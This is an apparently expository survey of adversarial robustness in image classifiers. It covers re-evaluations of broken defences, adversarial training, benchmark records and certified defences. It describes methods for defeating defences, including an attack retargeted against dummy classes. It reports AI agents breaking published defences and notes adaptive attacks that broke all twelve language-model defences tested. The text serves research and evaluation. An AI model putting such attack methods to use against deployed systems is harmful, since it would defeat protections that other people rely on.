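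**Flatness.** Besides the rounding problem that AutoAttack's ratio loss avoids, the gradient can nearly vanish when a calculation has many steps and each one shrinks it. Ten steps that each multiply it by 0.1 leave a ten-billionth of it. An evaluator can rescale the scores or change the loss. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) notes that the evaluator can also take a random first step away from the flat region.

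All three causes produce the same symptom: adversarial examples made on a different network succeed where a direct, white-box attack fails. A white-box attack has more information than any other, so it should do at least as well. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

### Re-evaluations from 2016 to 2020

Defensive distillation was an early defence that was later broken. The defender trains one network on ordinary labels, such as 100% "dog", and then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, such as 95% "dog". The softer labels were supposed to smooth the second network's responses, and it did resist the fast gradient sign method. But transferred adversarial examples often fooled it, and in 2016 Carlini and Wagner's attack overcame it on every picture. Distillation divides the network's scores by a constant during training but not afterwards, so the scores become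 much larger and the usual loss goes flat. This hinders attacks that use the gradient of that loss, but not attacks that use the scores directly.

Other researchers tried to detect and reject attacked pictures instead of classifying them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors, most of which looked for a statistical trace that attacks leave behind. An attacker can target a detector by adding its output to the loss, then searching for a picture that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. All ten detectors failed once the attack targeted the statistic they measured, according to the history in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for systems that look up documents.

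These early targets may have been unusually weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had a better sample because they took all the defences at one conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and attacks tailored to each one broke them. Adversarial training, which retrains a network on attacked pictures, was one of the two exceptions and has held up best since.

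After that, many authors began to include adaptive attacks, which take the defence's design into account, in their own papers. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences in 2020 and broke them too, even though, as *AutoDojo* (2026) points out, all thirteen had already used adaptive evaluation. An attack adapted to an earlier defence may not suit a newer one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attackers must know how a defence works and be free to change their strategy in response. They also advised evaluators to study a defence's code, because the description in the paper is often imperfect.

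Designing an attack by hand for every defence takes a lot of expert time, and AutoAttack was meant to catch the common mistakes without it. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from recent papers. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, though many of the networks kept a good part of their robustness.

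### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Defenders use one to clean a picture by adding enough random noise to overwhelm the attacker's perturbation, then having the model remove the noise. They pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

This is close to the worst case for an evaluator. The cleaning is random, so the attack has to average over many runs. It also has many steps, and computing an exact gradient through all of them takes a great deal of memory. A small error in the gradient can send the attack in a poor direction and make the defence seem more robust than it is. Talluri cites a 2024 paper, *DiffHammer*, that re-examines how robust these defences are.

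Purification also leaves the classifier unchanged. The decision boundary is still as close to a clean image as before, and the defence works only if the attacker cannot control the output of the cleaning step.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Defences can become tailored to the standard tests. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) re-tested a kind of defence that had scored very well under AutoAttack. This defence gives the network two outputs for each class. On CIFAR-10, for example, the class "dog" has a second output, "dummy dog", and training teaches the network to favour it for attacked pictures of dogs. The defence then converts any "dummy dog" output to "dog".

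Suppose a picture's scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "dummy dog" and 2 for "cat". AutoAttack searches for a change to the picture that puts another class's score above that of "dog". The easiest way is to raise "dummy dog", because the defence was trained to make that easy. The attack might end at 1 for "dog", 6 for "dummy dog" and 2 for "cat". This meets AutoAttack's criterion for success, but the defence reports "dummy dog" as "dog", so its answer doesn't change. The attack fails because it has the wrong objective, not because of a problem with the gradients.

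Yu and colleagues changed the attack to lower both scores, giving more weight to the larger, until a different real class wins. Measured robust accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%, well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017 for plain adversarial training. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but the dummy classes may well have made the network worse.

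Even a correct average can mislead about the weakest cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026), Jung and Szyller planted deliberately difficult cases in the training data. They estimated how close each CIFAR-10 training picture was to an ordinary network's decision boundary by taking the lead of the picture's class over the runner-up and subtracting the most that an attack could take away. They picked the closest 1%, replaced each label with the runner-up, so that a dog might become a "cat", and trained a defended network on the result. For each picture whose false label the network had learned, they then searched for a perturbation that would bring back the true label.

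With standard adversarial training, attacks succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary test pictures. With the same budget, they succeeded on 91.10% of the planted pictures, called canaries, and with half the budget on 61.13%. The rates for ordinary pictures and canaries don't measure quite the same thing, because a mislabelled dog is surrounded by correctly labelled dogs, and pushing it back to "dog" agrees with the rest of the data. The high rate for canaries partly reflects how small a region the network assigns to a false label.

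Jung and Szyller also found that three versions of adversarial training had similar robust accuracy but canary results ranging from 64.29% to 91.10%. Much of that difference arises because the percentages cover only the false labels each network had learned, which was 98% of them for the version with the lowest result and 67% for the version with the highest. As a share of all the planted pictures, the three results are about 61%, 63% and 71%. The search never succeeded within the guaranteed distance against defences that come with a proof.

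Carlini and colleagues asked whether AI agents could re-evaluate defences. They searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and found 211 clearly different defences with public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it depended on outdated software. They got defences from 46 papers working, in 51 versions, and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and it counts as breaking the defence if it pushes robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy.

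The agents followed the steps a human evaluator would take. The best model in the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with repeated steps. In one failure, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that added up the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never overcame a defence that masked its gradients.

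In the July 2025 conference version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. All their agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Those models are well behind today's, so current agents would probably break more. The 63% of real defences that survived may not be robust, since the agents often failed to get the code running. A successful attack doesn't always show that the original defence fails either, because some of the versions tested were simplified or poorly tuned.

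Defences of language models show the same pattern: *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that none of twelve withstood strong adaptive attacks.

### What repeated failure can show

A wrong inductive bias would produce this record of broken defences. If ordinary training puts the decision boundary very close to the pictures, adding a detector, a cleaning step or randomness does not move it, and a patient attacker will find it.

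Weak evaluation would produce much the same record of broken defences. A defence's designers usually test it themselves, and they have little reason to keep improving an attack once it fails. Some failures were plain mistakes. Jung and Szyller cite a 2024 case in which correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre.

A similar history in a neighbouring field supports this explanation. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attackers who reconstruct training data from a finished model. Those defences altered the gradients that attacks rely on, but researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks, and some of the privacy they reported was not real. The paper also finds that greater privacy against these attacks tends to mean lower adversarial robustness, so the two fields may not be entirely independent cases.

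Weak evaluation explains why the published figures were too high, but not why the networks had the errors that better attacks found.

Defences may also fail because the attacker goes last, with full knowledge of the published defence and as much time as needed. This matters a great deal in spam filtering, because the spammer can always invent a new kind of change. A fixed limit on the size of the change reduces the advantage. In the example of the ten points on a sheet of paper, an attacker who may move each point by 2 mm gains nothing by going last against the left-right rule, because its boundary is at least 10 cm from every point. Going last helps only if some changes within the limit still cause errors, or if the attacker can ignore the limit.

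A stronger claim is that the defender cannot win even in principle. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot left this question open in 2018, and only a proof could settle it. Attackers might have a lasting advantage because predicting the right answer for new inputs is statistically hard, or defenders might have one for a broad class of problems.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If poor testing were the only cause, the gap between reported and re-tested accuracy should shrink as tests improve, and defences that pass a good test should stay unbroken. The thirteen defences of 2020 and the dummy classes of 2026 are evidence against this, though in both cases the original tests had flaws that a careful evaluator could have found. If the main cause were the order of play, with the attacker moving after the defender, attackers should keep beating very different kinds of defence, except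 where a proof covers every input change within the budget.

If the learner's bias is to blame, defences that add machinery around an ordinary network should fail, and those that change the rule the network learns should do better. A fair test has to sort defences by their design, not their results. On that basis, the record fits the claim fairly well. Detectors and most of the masked defences left the learned rule more or less alone and failed, while adversarial training changes the rule and has lasted. Distillation fits less neatly, because it retrained the network and still failed. A few later proposals also change the learner, such as an ensemble that processes each picture at several resolutions.

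This record is not a fair sample of proposed defences, however. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to target batches of defences that share a weakness, and failed attacks may never be published. The nine defences from 2018 are the best check against this bias, because the conference's reviewers selected them rather than the attackers. Even there, the success of adversarial training cannot show whether the learner or the data is to blame, because the method works by adding altered pictures to the training set.

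## Retraining on attacks, and how far it has got

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence without a proof. The defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to give the correct answer on the attacked pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. Nearly everyone now builds on the 2017 version by Mądry and colleagues, who used the stronger PGD attack and stated exactly what the training should achieve.

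### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ(x + δ) for its output on the attacked picture, and y for the correct label. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimise the resulting loss. In the example of the ten points, a learner that minimises the worst-case loss under pushes of 2 mm has to learn the left-right rule rather than the height rule, whichever it would otherwise have learned.

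Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. On CIFAR-10, one training step usually goes like this:

1. Take a batch of, say, 1,024 pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each picture with ten steps of PGD.
3. Hold the attacked pictures fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Throw the perturbations away. The weights have changed, so the next batch needs new attacks.

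Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one to follow. The theorem applies only if the attack has found the perturbation that maximizes the loss, which PGD cannot guarantee.

The attack takes a lot of computation because every PGD step needs its own gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure this computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network on a picture. An ordinary training step takes about three forward passes, one to get the answer and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the weights. An attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient only for the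 picture. Ten attack steps and one weight update therefore take about 23. The popular variant TRADES brings the total to 27, nine times as many as ordinary training.

### TRADES

Plain adversarial training scores only the attacked picture. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, scores accuracy and stability separately:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the network gives the same probabilities for both pictures and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The constant β sets the weight given to stability.

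Suppose there are two classes. One network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean picture and 50% on the attacked one, so its two terms are 0.11 and 0.37. Another gives it 60% on both, so its terms are 0.51 and 0. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.47 against 0.51. With β = 5, the first network's total rises to 1.95, while the second's stays at 0.51. A high β favours less confident networks, which may partly explain why robust networks have low confidence.

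Raising β doesn't always increase robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), varied it for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and peaked at β = 3. Earlier work had found that β = 5 was best for the more common WideResNets, which slide small filters across the picture. TRADES can also mask gradients at some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate, according to work that Talluri reviews, so its results need the same checks as those of any other defence.

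### Overfitting and synthetic pictures

During adversarial training, the loss on the training pictures may keep falling and clean accuracy may stay stable while robust accuracy on test pictures gets worse. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, treat this robust overfitting as a central weakness of the method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) plots it for a small network trained with ten-step PGD. Robust test accuracy peaks right after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments, and then drops significantly. A simple remedy is to hold back some training pictures, test the network regularly on attacked versions of them, and keep the version of the network that does best.

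A network can also fit one kind of attack too closely. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained networks on ImageNet using attacks with very few steps, which take little compute. The largest network did worse than the medium-sized one against the first attack in AutoAttack. When the researchers trained the largest network with a two-step attack, it reached 47.60% robust accuracy and overtook the medium-sized one.

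The most effective remedy for robust overfitting has been more training pictures. Researchers train a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, then use it to generate millions of new pictures of dogs, ships and so on, each labelled with the class they requested. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on several mixtures of real and synthetic pictures, keeping the other settings the same, and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. With real pictures only, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy. With nine synthetic pictures for every real one, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%, and they were almost as high with synthetic pictures alone.

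The synthetic pictures contain no new observations, since the diffusion model was trained on only the same 50,000 photographs. They add the diffusion model's predictions of what other dogs and ships look like, which depend on that model's own inductive bias. The classifier's robust accuracy rose by 17 points even though its architecture and training method did not change in this comparison. That makes it harder to blame the classifier's bias alone, though it also suggests that one learner can acquire a better bias from another.

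### The record on CIFAR-10

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by the best known robust accuracy. A successful adaptive attack therefore lowers an entry's score. The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or on a search during classification because, as Huang and colleagues explain, adaptive attacks often break them. An ordinary network on the list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

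The table follows the best results at ε = 8/255. All but the last are on RobustBench.

| Year | Main change | Added pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
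| 2021 | Data augmentation | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Better diffusion model | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 15 points between the 2018 entry and the end of 2019, and took another six years to rise by 15 more. Most of the later progress came with extra training images. The best RobustBench entry that uses no extra images, real or synthetic, has a robust accuracy of 58.09%.

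The 2024 network still led the leaderboard in April 2026. Another version of it has an added component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. This version had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls it the most robust model on the list. But an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the component, so RobustBench ranks it second.

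Wu and colleagues' transformer is the first entry in the table with a different architecture. Trained on the same 50 million synthetic pictures for the same 2,000 rounds, a medium-sized transformer scored 71.31%. This was only slightly better than the best comparable WideResNet, which scored 70.69%, but the transformer had about a third of the parameters. A larger transformer trained for five times as many rounds scored 74.97%. Huang and colleagues' best network in 2026 is a medium-sized transformer that scored 72.03%, so the record has barely changed in two years.

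### ImageNet

Research on ImageNet usually allows changes of up to 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The 47.60% reached in 2022 came with a loss of about ten points of clean accuracy. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to the architecture made a significant difference. The most notable change replaced the layer that cuts the picture into separate patches with a few layers of overlapping filters.

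Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by using about a billion pictures from the web. Their largest network processed 5.12 billion pictures at low resolution and some 45 million at higher resolution, with only two or three attack steps for each. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues' 2026 networks, which are much smaller and were not adversarially trained on those web pictures, have robust accuracies of about 56%.

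### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved only because nobody has used enough computing power. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of different quality. The researchers measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, which is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of the training set:

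loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. For perfect synthetic pictures, the fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. With exponents this small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. A second fit gives robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which is about 90% when only E is left.

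Lower-quality synthetic pictures raise E. With the best generators the team had, E was about 0.56, which limits accuracy under attack to 84%. The network that set the 2024 record has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million synthetic pictures, 300 million of them unique, with one real picture for every seven synthetic ones. In the formula, the first two terms for this network are about 0.06 and 0.08, and the third, E, is 0.56. Their total corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, which matches the AutoAttack result. About four fifths of the predicted loss would remain even if the network and the training set grew without limit.

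The scaling law also indicated that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of compute, scored 71.59%, a percentage point more than the old 267-million-parameter network.

Reaching about 90%, which the team takes as human level, would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion, and the exact figure deserves little weight. The team's more flexible formula, fitted to the same experiments, gives an E of 0.52, which implies a ceiling of about 87%. The experiments also used only WideResNets, and Wu and colleagues' transformer has since passed the 2024 record.

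The team then checked whether people could do better on the 2,629 test pictures where AutoAttack had fooled the record network. Three team members and GPT-4, an AI model that can classify pictures, labelled the attacked versions. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 attacked pictures right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's would be 85.31% on the same assumption.

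An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

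So part of the benchmark's remaining error comes from pictures that the attack changed so much that the original label, such as "horse", is no longer correct. The size of that part is less certain. Three members of the research team are a small and unusual sample, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of these tiny pictures were unclear to begin with. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people, so 90.46% is a generous estimate of human robustness. Even the corrected figures leave a gap of 17 points between the network and people.

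### Lost clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the usual L∞ budget, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Against the best ordinary network of any kind, the gaps were 12, 18 and 29 points, in the same order.

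The comparison by architecture is fairer, but it could still overstate or understate the gap. For about half the networks, Bunzel found no ordinary result for exactly the same architecture and used a related one. On CIFAR-100, counting only exact matches shrinks the gap to 14 points. But many of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra pictures that the ordinary ones never had, so the gap may understate how much the training itself lowers accuracy.

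Robust networks now lose less clean accuracy than they used to, at least on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust networks there average 93.65% clean accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' network reaches 95.76%, while the best ordinary network has 99.50%. Theorems are needed to settle whether some loss is unavoidable, but any unavoidable loss must be smaller than the early results suggested.

### Perturbations left out of training

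Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value in a picture by 16 times the usual L∞ limit if the other values stay the same. Training only on L∞ attacks never exposes a network to such concentrated changes.

Huang and colleagues used both limits to test networks trained only on L∞ attacks. A WideResNet trained with 20 million synthetic pictures had a robust accuracy of 67.31% under the L∞ limit and 70.25% under the L2 limit. A larger one trained with 50 million pictures reached 70.69% under L∞, a gain of more than three points, but slipped to 69.78% under L2. Networks trained for this L2 limit reach about 85% or 86%. Adversarial training therefore gives a good deal of protection against a kind of perturbation it did not use, where an ordinary network would have almost none. But it leaves a gap of some 15 points, which the latest gains on the main benchmark have not always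 narrowed.

Defended networks do much worse when tested against a wider range of attacks. According to Talluri, MultiRobustBench tested 16 of them against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst case, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for networks that had improved on average. The test is very demanding because a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack, and accuracy also depends on how strong the strongest attacks were. But real attackers can also choose whichever attack works best.

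### Whether retraining corrects the bias

Adversarial training also protects networks against attacks they did not train on. The networks on RobustBench withstand attacks on pictures that were not in their training data, including attacks with different losses and more steps than the ones they trained on. They have learned a different rule, with a wider margin around most pictures. But when Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifiers on fooling images, an evolutionary algorithm kept finding new ones that worked just as well.

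Training on attacks seems to leave the learner's bias much the same, though. A WideResNet trained without them still has 0.0% accuracy under attack. Attacks change which rules fit the training data, and the learner then selects among the rules that remain. In the ten-point example, suppose the crosses and circles also differ slightly in ink shade. Training on points moved by 2 mm rules out height, but a learner biased toward narrow margins can then use shade instead of left-right position. It will withstand every 2 mm push but fail if the ink shade changes slightly. The gap between L∞ and L2 robustness is roughly what we would expect from such a learner.

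The need for so many pictures also suggests that the learner does not already prefer robust rules. If it did, it should not need 20 times as many pictures to halve one part of its loss. But robust classification may require far more data for any learner, in which case the shape of the curve is little evidence about this one's bias.

Huang and colleagues tried something closer to changing the preference itself. During adversarial training, they also rewarded the classifier for making its internal representation of an attacked picture resemble a diffusion model's representation of the clean picture. Without synthetic pictures, this raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% under the L∞ limit used in training, and from 62.28% to 66.10% under the L2 limit, which was not used in training. The gain was larger under L2 than under L∞ in all nine comparisons on CIFAR-10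 and ImageNet. If the extra reward had only helped the network resist more of the training attacks, the gain should have been larger under L∞.

A control experiment suggests that the source of the representation matters. Huang and colleagues took the same type of encoder as the diffusion model's, trained it to classify noisy pictures instead of generating clean ones, and used its representation as the target. With a million synthetic pictures, robust accuracy was 62.62% with this target, 63.35% with no target and 64.09% with the diffusion model's. The gains from the diffusion model are small next to those from extra pictures, but they come from a change in what the network tends to learn. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, concludes that a robust network does not necessarily categorize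 images as people do.

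## Guarantees that a prediction cannot be changed

When an attack on a picture fails, a stronger attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a particular picture within a stated distance, called the certified radius, changes a particular classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget.

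Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound, because a picture may be safe even if nobody can prove it. The two bounds can be far apart. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks had 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A verifier, a program that searches for a proof, had up to 600 seconds per picture and certified none of the first 500. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anything up to about 42%. Networks that De Palma trained to be easier to verify averaged 36.40% under attack and 35.05% certified, so their true average lies between those two figures.

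Exact proofs are hard because many networks are built from units that switch between two behaviors. A common one, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If no unit switches for any allowed perturbation, the network is linear over that range and the worst perturbation is easy to find. If 50 units can switch, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Verifiers skip most of them, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most certified results therefore come from classifiers designed or trained so that a proof that takes less computation is enough.

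### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into one that comes with certificates. The new classifier gives whichever answer the original one, called the base classifier, gives most often when the picture has random noise added. To certify a picture:

1. Make 100 copies and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Take the base classifier's most common answer as the candidate.
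2. Label another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound pA on the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. No other class can have a probability above pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is above one half, return the candidate and the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a bell curve, 99% of the area lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

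Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "dog". Then pA is about 0.99, pB is about 0.01, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.16 can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, unless the count was a one-in-a-thousand fluke.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except these probabilities. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the base classifiers with the same probabilities, the easiest to fool has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 1.16, and a perturbation has to be at least that large to bring the share of "dog" answers down to half. They also proved that the probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius. The calculation resembles the one that linked noise errors to nearby adversarial examples,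 except that the flat boundary is now the worst case rather than an assumption.

The radius is an L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, this certificate covers L∞ changes of up to about 5.3/255, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255. Changes within that budget can have an L2 norm of up to about 1.74. To certify them with the same noise, the network would have to give the same answer on about 99.975% of noisy copies. A given L2 radius covers smaller L∞ changes on larger pictures. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, an L2 radius of 1.0 covers L∞ changes of only about 0.66/255, less than one brightness step, though it also covers changes of eight steps if they are confined to 1,000 of the values.

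Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. On ImageNet they certified 49% of test pictures at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Later researchers put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise, much as purification defences do. The proof still holds because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

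However, the cleaned pictures are slightly wrong. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that led to especially misleading cleaned pictures and trained the classifier on those pictures. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0. They tested only 100 pictures, so each figure could be off by about nine points.

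### Interval bound propagation

A different method replaces each number in the picture with a range. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The computer computes the range of every unit in the first layer, then uses those ranges to get the next layer's, and continues to the output. If the correct class scores higher than every other class even in the worst case, the picture is certified.

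The ranges include every value the units can take, but they are often too wide. Suppose a picture is a single number x = 0.5, which can change by up to 0.1. Two units, a and b, both copy x, and the lead of "dog" over "cat" is 4a − 3b. Since a and b are always equal, the lead equals x and never drops below 0.4. But the interval calculation lets a and b vary separately, so its lowest lead is 4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.2, and the proof fails. With a budget of 0.05, the lowest lead is 0.15 and the proof succeeds.

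This slack builds up from layer to layer, so interval bounds are of little use on a normally trained network. Certified training includes the worst-case leads in the loss, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow. Tighter bounds exist, but De Palma notes that the loosest ones have worked best in training because they give a smoother loss.

Training on interval bounds alone gives a CIFAR-10 network 48.51% clean accuracy and 35.28% certified accuracy at 8/255. Newer methods mix the interval loss with a loss on attacked pictures, then use a slower verifier after training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) also trained the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher of the same design. Their network reached 53.69% clean and 35.84% certified accuracy. The teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy,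 and its accuracy under attack was about five points higher than their network's, but the verifier could not certify it on any of the first ten pictures, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a classifier's scores have a known constant L under the L2 norm, its certified radius is

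R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because one perturbation can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the radius is about 0.42. Computing it takes only one run of the network.

Finding a network's exact constant is NP-hard (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025). Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, but it is usually much higher than the exact value. If ten layers can each double a change, the product is 1,024, even if no single change would double in all ten. Designers therefore hold each layer's constant to 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length.

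*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture, an ordinary one and one with a limited Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the scores can change for a given change in the input. The ordinary network's top score was 10.2 above the next highest, but a change to the picture with an L2 size of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The limited network had a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no smaller change could alter its prediction. A large lead is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known.

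Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This is a handicap now that a transformer holds the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

Networks that limit how much a small input change can alter their output used to gain little from extra size. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the picture's features and kept the matrices close to orthogonal at every training step. They trained networks with up to two billion parameters. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This fits a theorem that links smoothness to model size.

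### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the leading results in these recent papers. Two older methods still led at the budgets shown. SortNet is a Lipschitz-limited design, and SmoothAdv adds adversarial training to smoothing.

| Pictures | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | Interval bounds, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
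| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz limit, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 46.6% |
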